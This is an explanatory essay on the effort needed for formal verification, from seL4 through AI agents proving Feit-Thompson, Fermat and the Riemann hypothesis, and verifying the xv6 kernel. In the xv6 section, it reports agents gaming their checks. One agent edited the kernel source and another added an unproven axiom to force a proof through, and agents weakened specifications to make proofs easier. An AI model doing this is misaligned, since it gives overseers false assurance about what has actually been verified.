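The case for a higher number comes from Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*. For each lemma in seL4 and two other large software proofs in Isabelle, they compared the number of distinct definitions behind its statement with the number of lines needed to prove it. The sample had 15,018 lemmas and about 215,000 lines of proof. The relationship was quadratic, so a statement with twice as many definitions needed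 about four times as much proof.

Two other findings connect this to labour. The seL4 team found that specification size grows in proportion to code size, and Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found that effort grows in proportion to proof length. If all three relationships hold, effort grows with the square of the amount of code. A million lines is a hundred times the size of seL4, so verifying them would take 10,000 times the effort, or 200,000 person-years.

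Heiser finds the quadratic result intuitive, since more code means both more facts to preserve and more places that could violate them. But Klein and colleagues point out that the three studies measured different things, so together they don't fully establish how effort grows with code size. A wider study of Isabelle's public archive of proofs found a good quadratic fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries, although software proofs fitted best. In most projects, the fit is also much weaker unless one ignores definitions that the finished proof never uses, which nobody can identify beforehand. The relationship is even less reliable between projects. CertiKOS has a specification less than a third the size of seL4's, so the square law would predict about a twelfth as much proof, but it has more than half as much.

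If the square law holds, dividing a system into independent modules greatly reduces the proof effort. Each of k equal modules has 1/k of the specification and takes 1/k² of the effort, so all of them together take 1/k. A million-line system divided into a hundred independent modules of 10,000 lines each would take 2,000 person-years, which is the original estimate. The simple extrapolation therefore already assumes this division, with each module as interconnected internally as seL4. A thousand independent modules of 1,000 lines each would take only 200 person-years.

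Heiser calls his own calculation vastly oversimplified. The specifications of the parts usually add up to more than the specification of the whole, and somebody has to prove that the parts work together. He also thinks that verifying seL4 in parts would not have helped. A microkernel is what remains after designers have moved everything separable out of the kernel, so almost every part of it depends on almost every other. That makes seL4's 10,000 lines unusually hard to verify, and a file system or network driver of the same size should be easier. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) describes LionsOS, an operating system made of small modules with narrow interfaces. seL4 enforces the boundaries between the modules so that people can verify each one separately.

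Reuse would lower the estimate too. The seL4 team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years, because the tools and libraries already existed and the team had learned how to do it. At that rate, a million lines would take about 700 person-years. The six person-years were only a forecast, however, and in 2025 Heiser did not expect anyone to verify a system truly like seL4 at significantly lower cost "anytime soon".

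Existing software would probably take more work per line to verify than seL4 did, because seL4's team designed the kernel with the proof in mind. They avoided features of C that complicate proofs, such as calls through function pointers. They kept interrupts mostly disabled while the kernel ran, and they verified it for a single processor only, since proofs about code running in parallel are much harder. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) contrasts seL4 with PikeOS, a commercial kernel whose developers did not adapt it for verification. The Verisoft XT project set out to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running several operating systems on one machine, but ended up demonstrating its methods on a small idealised version. Software for training AI models runs on many processors at once and was seldom written with proofs in mind.

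The work therefore depends less on the number of lines than on how well the code divides into separate parts and how much of it needs to be proved. Boeing's Little Bird, an experimental helicopter that can fly without a pilot, ran seL4 on its mission computer, with unverified Linux in a separate compartment. Security testers had full control of Linux but could not break out and affect the rest of the system. This shows how a small verified program can limit the damage from a large unverified one, though it doesn't prove that the helicopter was secure.

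### Keeping the proof up to date

Long before seL4, critics saw the constant revision of software as a fatal problem for verification. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes a 1979 critique by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis: "The discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification." They called programming discontinuous because a small change to a program can have large effects on what it does.

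The seL4 records show that re-proving the kernel after a local optimisation always took little effort, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. Adding a system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts, memory tables and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years of re-verification, about a third of the time the team had spent on verification until then.

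The worst case was adding a single-use capability for replying to a message, which the kernel deletes after use. The change affected less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, 17 percent of the original proof effort. Many invariants relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under careful restrictions, but it now did both while passing messages. Some conditions the proof needed were false on the new code paths, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

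The conclusion of the 1979 critique has held up less well. By 2014 the team had kept its proofs up to date for years as the kernel changed. A server rechecked the proofs after every code change and identified the parts that no longer worked. The team also avoided one common kind of maintenance, because the verified code had no implementation bugs to fix.

The work of proof slowed some changes down. seL4's developers tried new features in an experimental branch and discussed them with the verification team before adding them to the main version. In 2014 the fastest unverified version of seL4's message passing took 188 processor cycles, while the verified one took 227. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but said that it kept changing and that re-verifying it brought diminishing returns.

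The finished proof also greatly reduced the work needed for some later proofs. For example, the team proved for the abstract specification that a program cannot change data without permission, and refinement extended the result to the C code. This took 7.4 person-months, which they estimated was a tenth of what a direct proof about the C code would have needed.

Proving confidentiality, the property that a program cannot learn another's secrets, took 40.7 person-months. Refinement does not automatically preserve this property. If a specification allows the scheduler to pick any thread, it also allows a scheduler whose choice depends on a secret, and other programs could then infer the secret from what runs next. The team had to remove such open choices from the abstract specification and repair the existing proofs before finishing the confidentiality proof.

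Even this result does not cover secrets that leak through timing. When two programs share a cache, one can sometimes learn what the other has been doing by timing its own memory accesses. The hardware model in the seL4 proofs includes neither caches nor time, so Klein and colleagues say the proofs do not exclude such leaks. Researchers in the same group have since worked on ways to prevent them, called time protection, and on proving that the prevention works. This requires a more detailed hardware model and more proof, and the details differ between processors.

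## The same theorem proved again by AI agents

On 15 July 2026, a project led by Yawara Ishida of A.I.System Research, Inc. completed a proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem in Lean, with AI agents writing nearly all of the code. People had spent six years writing an earlier formal proof of the theorem, so comparing the two is a good way to check how much expert time such proofs still need.

The Lean statement is about as short as the one in Coq, and it uses only terms that Mathlib already contained.

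### From one theorem to three textbooks

The agents worked from the same two books as Gonthier's team. Helmut Bender and George Glauberman's book covers the half of the proof about maximal subgroups, and Thomas Peterfalvi's covers the half about characters. For background, the agents used a graduate textbook by Martin Isaacs. Bender and Glauberman often cite a 1968 textbook by Daniel Gorenstein instead of giving a proof, and the agents wrote out Gorenstein's proof when neither Isaacs's textbook nor Mathlib had one.

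They formalised background that includes the theory of Hall subgroups, which extend Sylow subgroups from one prime to a set of primes. From Peterfalvi's book they formalised the Dade isometry, which maps certain functions on a subgroup to functions on the whole group while preserving their inner products.

After proving the theorem, the project set out to formalise every numbered result in the Isaacs, Bender–Glauberman and Peterfalvi books. According to Reservoir, an audit on 16 July counted 815 of these, of which 213 were still to do and another 54 had been proved only in a narrower form than the book's. Some of the audit's labels were wrong, and the project later settled on 775 results. By 8 August, all 775 were either proved in the project at full strength or already in Mathlib. Exercises and unnumbered remarks are still unfinished.

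The code has since grown to about 841,000 lines, but much of it is unrelated to groups of odd order. The largest item, at 65,000 lines, is Graham Higman's classification of Suzuki 2-groups, whose orders are powers of two. Another 29,000 lines support one case of a theorem about groups that contain the quaternion group, which has eight elements. By Lagrange's theorem, a group of odd order cannot contain a Suzuki 2-group or the quaternion group.

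The agents also produced one new mathematical result. Peterfalvi had asked whether a certain hypothesis in a combinatorial problem connected with the theorem could hold for the prime 3, and the question had been open in print since 1993. On 13 August the agents proved that the hypothesis cannot hold for 3, and Lean checked the proof the same day.

Reservoir lists dates for these milestones but not the start date, the human hours or the model cost. Without those figures, we can't make the most useful comparison, which is between the agents' work and the 30 to 90 person-years that the Coq proof probably took.

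### What the agents had that the Coq team lacked

In 2006 the Coq team had to build nearly all of its algebra. Ishida's agents started with Mathlib, which has about 2.2 million lines and already included linear algebra and Galois theory. The agents still had to build a great deal of group theory.

The agents could also consult the Coq proof. They translated nothing from it, but it showed that the books' argument could be fully formalized and how to get past the difficult passages. It has been public for over a decade, so the models had probably also seen it in training.

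Other people did translate the Coq proof. Within days of Ishida's proof, the benchmark that had posed the theorem as a challenge accepted more Lean proofs, the first of which was a port from Coq. Morrison's *Feit–Thompson odd-order theorem*, the benchmark's entry for the problem, had noted that no Lean port existed. Porting a proof is easier than working from textbooks, but if agents can port a large library from one proof assistant to another, people no longer have to build it separately for each.

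The 2026 proof therefore shows that agents can write a formal proof of this size from textbooks when a good general library exists and somebody has already formalised the same argument. It doesn't show how well they would do on an argument that nobody had formalised before. Fermat's Last Theorem is a better test of that.

### Fermat in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on a great deal of earlier work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading an effort to formalise it in Lean since 2024. According to *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, the theorem was the last one left on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 formalisation challenges.

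Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, finished first. Dozens of Claude agents worked from 7 to 17 August 2026 and produced a complete proof in 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. They generated about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

People contributed very little during the run. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally set priorities, for example by asking for a theorem of Barry Mazur's "to be done soon". But according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, 106 files are adapted from two human projects, one of them Buzzard's.

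Several earlier runs had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The Columbia University laboratory DAPLab (2026) adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. The successful run used Prove2Me, a Columbia platform that keeps all the theorem statements in one shared graph, with links showing which theorems each proof depends on. An agent could see from the graph what was still unproved and what it was allowed to use.

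The platform also stored statements and proofs in separate files, which made Lean run faster. It attached a plain-language description to each statement so that agents could find existing results instead of proving them again. Before an agent worked on a new statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it at 9:40 that evening.

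The last run could draw on the results of the failed runs before it, which supplied about 7 percent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* therefore goes too far in treating the platform as the only difference between failure and success. Eleven days also understates the total time, since it leaves out the earlier runs. Still, coordination was clearly a serious obstacle, as it had been for Gonthier's team.

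A team at Meta had the same problem some months earlier. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents formalised a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, in one week. In early experiments, one agent wrote all the definitions and statements and assigned each theorem to another agent, but this failed on anything longer than a simple paper or chapter. The team then copied the way programmers work together. Some agents drafted statements and others proved them. Two reviewers had to approve every change, one for the mathematics and one for the quality of the code.

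That project used about 30,000 agents and produced 130,000 lines of code. Gloeckle and colleagues count some 3,300 of the agents as successful. The project cost around $100,000, or $200 a page. At Barendregt and Wiedijk's rate of one work-week per textbook page, a person would have needed about ten years. The team deliberately chose a book that builds directly on Mathlib, so the cost excludes the kind of groundwork that took up most of the Feit-Thompson project.

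The cost of the Fermat proof is less certain. The Next Web estimates $300,000 by multiplying six billion output tokens by the public price of a comparable model, and notes that Anthropic's own costs would be lower. But this estimate leaves out the text that the agents read. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, logged the tokens used in a much smaller Lean project, which would have cost about $13,000 at list prices. About $10,000 of that was for reloading material the agent had already seen, mostly Lean files and error messages. If the Fermat agents read and wrote in similar proportions, the list price would have been well over a million dollars. Buzzard's own grant is about that size, £1 million over five years, and he reasonably wondered aloud whether Anthropic had spent more.

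### Seventeen million lines, then 76,000

The Coq proof of the Feit-Thompson theorem has at least 150,000 lines, Ishida's project has 841,000 and the Fermat proof has 13 million. But we can learn very little about an AI-written proof from its length, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed in November 2026.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

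*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the two versions have identical theorem statements and that the short one passed every check on 26 November. The proof had shrunk by a factor of more than 200 in five days.

Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers had tried to shorten the original automatically by deleting everything the final theorem did not depend on. This removed only about 8 percent of the code, and the result never compiled. The theorem depended on the rest, and the eventual 99.5 percent reduction came from rewriting the proof.

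Most of the original was groundwork. The final argument took up only 6.6 percent of it, but that was still more than a million lines, about fifteen times the length of the entire short version, including its groundwork. Both the groundwork and the final argument in the original could have been much shorter.

A shorter proof is not always better. Sernau's team also released a documented edition for human readers, with about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition.

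An even longer Lean library confirms the Riemann hypothesis only up to a height of 10^8, where nobody had doubted it. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes its length as 66 million lines, excluding documentation and blank lines. That is nearly 900 times as long as the compact proof of the full hypothesis.

When people write proofs by hand, length roughly indicates effort because somebody has to work on every line. An agent can produce another thousand lines for very little money, and nobody has much reason to remove them once the checker accepts the proof. The cost per line also varies widely, from about 77 cents for the combinatorics textbook to about 2 cents for the Fermat proof, if one accepts the $300,000 estimate for the latter. At those rates, Ishida's project could have cost anything from $20,000 to $650,000, so its length can't replace the missing records.

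A proof's length affects how convenient it is to use. According to Jay, the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer if Mathlib is already compiled. Buzzard found that the Fermat proof takes almost twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib. A library this slow to compile is awkward to build on, even if every theorem in it is correct.

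### Whether anyone can build on AI-written libraries

The benchmark that accepted Ishida's proof is intended to measure only whether code is correct, not whether it is readable or reusable, as its organisers explain in lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*.

In spring 2026, Ilin and Nugent used Claude to formalise Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result in algebraic geometry. Sheaf cohomology assigns to a space a sequence of groups that measure obstructions to fitting local data together, and the theorem is that these groups are trivial in degrees above the space's dimension. The researchers wrote the formal statement themselves and gave Claude a textbook proof to follow. Claude produced a complete formal proof of about 5,000 lines in nine days of work. One of the researchers, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing it as if it were a contribution to a library.

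The overall structure was right, which the reviewer thought remarkable, but the definitions were bad. Claude had introduced 62 of its own, and the reviewer considered only one of them properly done. Claude probably did that one well because it could copy a similar definition in Mathlib.

Some definitions were too narrow. Claude defined a construction on sheaves only for abelian groups, which was all the proof needed, although mathematicians also want it for rings. Other definitions were pointless. One was a new name for the statement that n is less than the dimension of X, which Lean can already express directly. Such a name does harm because it hides the inequality, and Lean's automatic tools choose their next step based on the form of an expression.

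Claude and a second agent, Codex, then spent about two weeks revising the code in response to the review. They carried out specific requests well, such as removing an unnecessary assumption from a theorem, even when this meant changing many files. They rarely found similar problems on their own, and their definitions did not noticeably improve. When the reviewer asked for a proper set of basic lemmas about cohomology, the agents instead added a lemma each time a later proof needed one and ended up with a file of almost 800 lines.

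This evidence comes from one theorem and one reviewer, and stronger models have come out since. But the agents were weak at designing definitions that work well together, which was the part that took Gonthier's team longest. Agents make bad definitions and then do the resulting extra work themselves. This uses many tokens, but it no longer prevents them from finishing a large proof.

Ishida's project suggests that agents can do better when they are told exactly how general a result should be. The July audit found 54 results stated too narrowly, and by August none were left. Each had to match a numbered statement in a textbook, so it was clear when the work was done. Ilin and Nugent also saw agents succeed when a request had a definite end point. Writing a good definition has no such end point, because the definition's value depends on proofs that nobody has written yet.

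Buzzard is more optimistic about reuse. He told Anthropic the Fermat proof shows that such machine-written work is "robust enough to be built upon", since the proof has many layers. That seems right for agents, because the proof's 29,511 theorems build on one another and agents could find and use theorems they had not written. But the agents proved the deep theorems of Mazur and others only in the special cases the Fermat proof needed, so anyone who needs the general versions will have to redo much of the work.

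The maintainers of a shared library want something different. Anthropic describes the Fermat code as "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept." Buzzard, one of Mathlib's maintainers, says the library does not accept AI reviews and human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code, because most of what people submit is poor. According to The Next Web, Mathlib already had about 3,000 open proposed changes in September, more than 600 of them active in the review queue.

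Machine-written mathematics could instead be kept outside Mathlib. Ilin and Nugent think that code with far too many specialised lemmas could still be useful in a large collection that agents search. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an AI-maintained archive of this general kind, with more than a hundred projects originally written for many different versions of Lean. Ishida's agents kept their library separate from Mathlib but followed its naming and style conventions, so that people could move the more general parts into Mathlib later.

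### What mathematicians still need experts for

The number of people who can write large formal proofs, which Kleppmann estimated at perhaps a few hundred worldwide, no longer limits the formalisation of mathematics. In September 2026, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by theoretical computer scientists, compared Lean to Python and observed that people can now have AI write either. The organisers of lean-eval had hoped that most of their problems would be out of reach when the benchmark opened. By September, the leading system had solved 264 of them.

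Formalising a theorem with AI agents doesn't necessarily require a large company's budget. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Ilin and Nugent used a $200 subscription for their project, which would have cost $13,000 at list prices.

Experts still have to check that the agents have proved what they were asked to prove. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, provides an example. Its author asked the model GPT-5.6-Sol to formalise the paper, and the model worked continuously for eight days. On the second day it found and repaired gaps in the original arguments that several AI reviews had missed. But a later comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches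 of the formalised main theorem still relied on assumptions absent from the paper. The proof checker had not flagged them because it checks only that a theorem follows from its stated assumptions.

Checking that the formal statement matches the textbook is quick for Feit-Thompson, because the statement is one line in standard terms, but it takes much more work for the other 774 results in Ishida's library. AI agents wrote nearly all the statements, and people have not reviewed everything. Reservoir warns readers to be sceptical about whether each statement matches its textbook. The project labels its theorems with the books' numbering so that anyone can compare them.

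Understanding a proof also takes expert time, which formalisation has done less to reduce. Two days after the Riemann hypothesis proof came out, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI models. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims, none of which it proves outright. The formal proof was complete and checked by then, so mathematicians could be confident that the theorem was true well before they could understand why.

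All the formalisations of known theorems also drew on earlier expert work. Wiles, Feit, Thompson and many others had found the arguments, and textbook authors had spent years making them clear. The agents mainly took over the translation into a formal language, which had taken a team of specialists six years for the Coq proof. With a new program, agents usually have to find the argument too, because its authors rarely write anything like Bender and Glauberman's book.

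## Software proofs written with AI agents

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that they verified an operating-system kernel in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs. The kernel, xv6, is a small version of Unix made for teaching. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, slightly fewer than the seL4 kernel, which took about 20 person-years to verify.

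In several ways xv6 is harder to verify than seL4. It runs on several processor cores at once, allows interrupts while the kernel is working, and includes a file system. The seL4 proof avoided nearly all of this. Unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed for verification, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in it except to fix bugs.

### From the processor to the whole kernel

The proof starts from a formal model of the machine. RISC-V International, the body behind the RISC-V processor design, publishes a precise description of what a core does, and a tool translates it into Rocq. The description includes the steps within an instruction, such as looking up an address in the page table, which maps a program's addresses to physical memory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, the disk, the serial console and power failures.

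They then compiled xv6 and loaded the resulting bytes into Rocq. The proofs are about these 8,725 machine instructions, not the C code, so they have to justify whatever the compiler did. For example, xv6 divides the distance between two memory addresses by 360, the size of a process record in bytes. The compiler, GCC, turned this division into a right shift by three bits, which divides by 8, followed by a multiplication by the inverse of 45 modulo 2^64. This gives the right answer only because the distance is always a multiple of 360, so the proof depends on that fact.

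Each function in the kernel has its own specification and proof. The main difficulty is that eight cores run at once, and any of them might change the memory that a function is using. There are too many possible orders of events to check each one, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich use concurrent separation logic, in which each piece of memory has at most one owner at a time and code may change only what it owns.

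Their example is a function that acquires a lock, adds one to a shared counter and releases the lock. While the lock is free, the counter belongs to the lock. Acquiring the lock transfers the counter to the function, which must give it back before releasing the lock. While it owns the counter, the function loads it, adds one and stores the result. The proof can treat these three steps as if there were only one core, because no other code can own the counter at that time. A general theorem about the logic guarantees that functions proved correct this way also behave correctly when they run together.

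Specifications usually describe what is true when a function finishes. But functions don't exist at the level of the processor, which executes instructions until someone turns it off. The xv6 specifications therefore state that it is safe to run the machine from the start of a function if it is safe to continue from the point where the function returns. Whoever proves the calling function has to prove that continuing is safe.

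The proof of a function also assumes the specifications of any functions it calls, and a separate file connects that proof to the proofs of those functions. These connections end at the first instruction a core executes at power-on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then derive one theorem about the whole system, which limits what may appear on the console after each command a user types.

Agents wrote many of the intermediate specifications as well as the proofs. If two of these specifications don't fit together, the checker rejects the proof of the final theorem, so people can review the intermediate specifications less carefully.

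The kernel must also stay safe when it runs unverified programs. To prove this, the agents showed that every instruction such a program could execute either changes only what the program is allowed to change or returns control to the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also added a sandbox to xv6 and proved that a program inside it cannot modify any file that was not already open to it. Code that confines an AI agent needs this kind of guarantee, although real sandboxes are far more complicated.

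The finished development has 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Tools generated about 331,000 of them, including the translated processor model and the bytes of the kernel, and agents wrote the other 1.27 million.

### Eleven bugs in xv6

The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in grep, a program that searches text. Some were simple oversights. For example, xv6 did not clear a RISC-V core's instruction cache after loading a new program, so the core could execute cached instructions from an earlier program that had occupied the same memory.

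Another bug was a race between two processes. When a process deleted a file, the kernel marked the file's record on disk as free slightly before the process gave up its reference to the record. If a second process created a file in that gap, it could get the same record. If it then deleted that file, the record was lost until the next reboot. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a bug, because both processes have to act within a very short time.

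An agent came across the effects of this race without recognising it. It was trying to prove a claim about allocating file records that the race made false. On one attempt it changed the xv6 source code to make the proof work, and on another it added the claim it needed as an axiom. Neither change got into the project. The agent had no permission to alter the official copy of xv6, and an automatic report listed every axiom the main theorem relied on.

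Two parts of the kernel wrote to the console under separate locks, so together they could send it more than it could hold. Agents had proved each part correct separately. The conflict appeared only when the agents tried to combine the proofs, because each proof assumed that its part owned the console.

The researchers found one bug just by writing a specification. A command to kill process number zero, which should do nothing, marked an unused slot in the process table as killed, so some future process would die as soon as it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal rules. An agent could have proved that the code behaved this way, but a person had to recognize that the behavior was unwanted.

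### What the agents did well

Agents were good at proving that a function met its specification, once the specification was clear and someone had decided which code owned what. The typical prompt was 13 words long, and many were as simple as "finish the consoleintr proof".

The agents were also good at repairing proofs. Because the proofs are about exact bytes, even a small change to the C code can move instructions and break proofs throughout the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved to a new version of the xv6 source 26 times. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and needed two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, because the new source added a check and the specification had to change as well. The 25 updates that could be measured took 1.8 percent of the agents' total running time.

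This weakens the 1979 argument that constant revision makes verification unworkable. The seL4 team took about a person-year to re-verify its worst change, though comparing that with the xv6 updates is not quite fair, since most of those only moved addresses. Still, it would hardly be practical for people to repair proofs about machine code after every recompile, and the agents did this routinely.

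After finishing the proof in Rocq, the researchers had an agent translate all of it into Lean. This took some supervision, but far less than the original work. The Lean version is about half as long, and the computer checks it about five times as fast. When one of the two researchers switched the project to Lean, the other barely noticed, because by then they were discussing the proof with the agents at a level where the choice of proof language made little difference.

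### Where the agents needed help

The agents were poor at choosing abstractions. Their first specifications for the file system described the contents of individual disk blocks, and these became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. The researchers made the agents define files, directories and inodes (the records that describe files) as abstract objects and state the specifications in those terms. The agents then completed the proofs. Ilin and Nugent saw the same weakness in agents working on mathematics.

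People also did most of the setup for arguments about concurrency, deciding which lock owns which data and when ownership passes from one function to another. Agents could use an ownership scheme well but were bad at inventing one.

Without a good plan, agents sometimes produced lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal. One agent, asked to prove that the kernel stays safe whatever program it runs, started stating theorems about every possible instruction and all possible memory contents. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that whenever this happened, they had not fully understood the problem themselves. They stopped the agent, discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three of the problems took three attempts each.

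The instructions are therefore partly to blame, but the failed attempts were also useful. When the researchers were unsure about a specification, they sometimes had an agent try to prove it, expecting the attempt to fail, because the point of failure showed them what they had overlooked. This makes sense only if a proof attempt takes little time. A team of human experts could not have spent months on a proof just to find out what was wrong with its statement.

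Agents could also correct one another. While adapting the proofs to a more realistic model of shared memory, one agent spent about two days repeatedly finding flaws in its own design and revising it. The researchers then gave its design documents to a second agent for review, and later to a third. The plan went back and forth about ten times in a few hours, and the reviewers found new problems each time. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours.

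Changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the project because one change can affect many other files. It was even slower when nobody knew beforehand how strong a specification had to be. While trying to prove the theorem about the console, the researchers repeatedly found that the specification of some system call was too weak. Each time, they strengthened it, repaired everything that depended on it and tried again, which took about an hour.

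At first, each function's specification and proof were in the same file, and agents often weakened the specification to make the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved specifications and proofs into separate files, which made it clear to agents what they were allowed to edit.

Many of these problems were already familiar in 2025. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert describes using the agent Claude Code to formalise an old research paper about concurrent programs. The agent often got stuck when a change affected much of the project. In rare cases it misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into comments and relied on those comments later. After 2,535 lines of Lean, the expert had finished about half the plan and thought the work would probably have gone faster by hand. The xv6 project had similar problems, but its agents wrote about 500 times as many lines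 and certainly saved a lot of time.

### How much human time the proof took

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, or about 30 a day each, totaling 160,000 words. The agents ran for 2,153 hours, including time spent waiting for Rocq to check proofs. These figures come from the session transcripts, about 9 percent of which are missing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich do not report their own working hours.

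The model subscriptions cost under $3,000, or about 45 cents per line of xv6, plus server rent. Subscriptions can be far cheaper than paying for each token. If the discount was as large as in Ilin and Nugent's project, the xv6 work would have cost nearly $200,000 at list prices. That is $30 per line, compared with $362 for seL4, although the seL4 figure includes salaries and the xv6 figure doesn't.

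If both researchers worked full-time for all 102 days, the project took 0.56 person-years. That is roughly 12,000 lines of code per person-year, compared with 500 for seL4. If they worked half-time, which is quite possible for people with other duties, the rate was roughly 24,000 lines per person-year.

Several things besides the agents helped the two researchers. Kaashoek co-wrote xv6, and both had worked on verified file systems for about a decade. They also started with an existing logic, Iris, and an existing processor model. But even excluding the nine person-years that the seL4 team spent on tools and libraries, the seL4 rate is only about 900 lines per person-year. Agents seem to have cut the expert time by a large factor, perhaps around ten, though one project is not enough to calculate it exactly.

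The xv6 development has a higher proof-to-code ratio than seL4, however, with 240 lines of Rocq for each line of the kernel, compared with about 20 lines of proof per line of code in seL4. The 240 includes generated files, general theory about the processor and proofs about programs other than the kernel. The files that agents wrote specifically about the kernel total 725,000 lines, for a ratio of 109. Agents also deliberately made some proofs longer by spelling out steps that Rocq could have found automatically, because the longer version is faster to check. The Lean version is half as long, so the ratio depends on many things besides how hard the kernel was to verify.

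The two projects also proved different things. The xv6 theorem is a safety property, so it restricts what the system may output but does not require any output. The researchers have not proved that every process eventually makes progress, which would be a liveness property, a guarantee that something good eventually happens. The seL4 proof does show that every system call finishes.

The xv6 proof also does not cover non-interference, a confidentiality property that the seL4 team proved separately. This is a serious gap for a sandbox around an AI agent, because a program that cannot damage anything outside the sandbox might still read or leak secrets.

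### A million lines at the new rate

A million lines is about 150 times the size of xv6. If each xv6-sized part took as much work as xv6 did, the whole would take about 84 person-years, compared with 2,000 at the seL4 rate. Subscriptions would add $450,000. Eighty-four person-years would be a lot of work for the few hundred experts in Kleppmann's estimate, but not impossible.

This assumes that the million lines divide into 150 parts that people can verify separately. If they don't, and effort grows with the square of the size, as some of the seL4 data suggest, the total would be more than 12,000 person-years. The square law describes proofs that people wrote and might not hold for agents. But on xv6, too, revising facts that much of the code relied on took the longest.

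Checking time could also become a problem. A complete check of the xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a machine with 24 cores. Separate files can be checked in parallel, so a larger project could use more machines, but agents still have to wait for the results before continuing.

Verifying large programs would also require many people with Kaashoek and Zeldovich's expertise. Their prompts were short, but in some of them they chose the abstraction an agent should use, which took a thorough understanding of both xv6 and separation logic. An 84-person-year project could take much longer if its staff had less experience.

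### Other programs with proofs by agents

Two other examples come from the team behind F*, a programming language with its own proof checker. According to the team's *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, agents wrote a verified garbage collector for the programming language OCaml, with more than 100,000 lines of proof. The collector compiles to C and can replace the one in OCaml 4.14.0. Agents also wrote a verified implementation of TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. Its code and proofs together exceed 100,000 lines, and it can exchange data with OpenSSL, the widely used conventional implementation.

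These programs do the jobs of real software, so xv6 is not an isolated success. The F* team gives no hours or costs for either, so we can't work out a rate. Their advice, which agrees with the experience at MIT, is that people need to think carefully about the abstractions so that agents can write the proofs and people can understand what the agents have proved.

Experts directed all of these projects, so benchmarks give a better idea of what models can do without expert guidance. Several benchmarks use theorems from seL4. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on explanations of individual steps in the seL4 proofs. The model writes each proof in full without testing steps in Isabelle, and it proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems. The best earlier result they cite was 27.06 percent, for GPT-4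 on a different set of 340 theorems.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a step-by-step method whose best result was 77.6 percent. A model suggests the next step of a proof, while conventional tools repair rejected steps and finish easy goals. The three results come from different selections of theorems, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress.

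Even a perfect score would not mean that a model could have verified seL4, because people had already worked out the invariants and the benchmarks supply the statement of each theorem. Zhang and colleagues also supply relevant definitions and earlier lemmas. On the other hand, the systems tested are more limited than the agents that worked on xv6, which could add their own lemmas, read the rest of the project and keep trying for hours.

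### Whole repositories

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on something closer to a complete project. It adapts 43 real code repositories to Lean, including distributed systems, smart contracts and widely used Python libraries. The agent receives the data types, the list of functions and the specifications, and has to write the functions and the proofs. In a small example about bank accounts, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. An agent solves a repository only if it proves every specification.

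The best agent solved 27 of the 43. Every agent failed on the same ten repositories, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for the proofs. Most of the unsolved specifications were about facts that involve several modules, such as whether the parts of a protocol stay consistent with each other. Agents tried to prove these specifications one at a time instead of building a library of shared lemmas.

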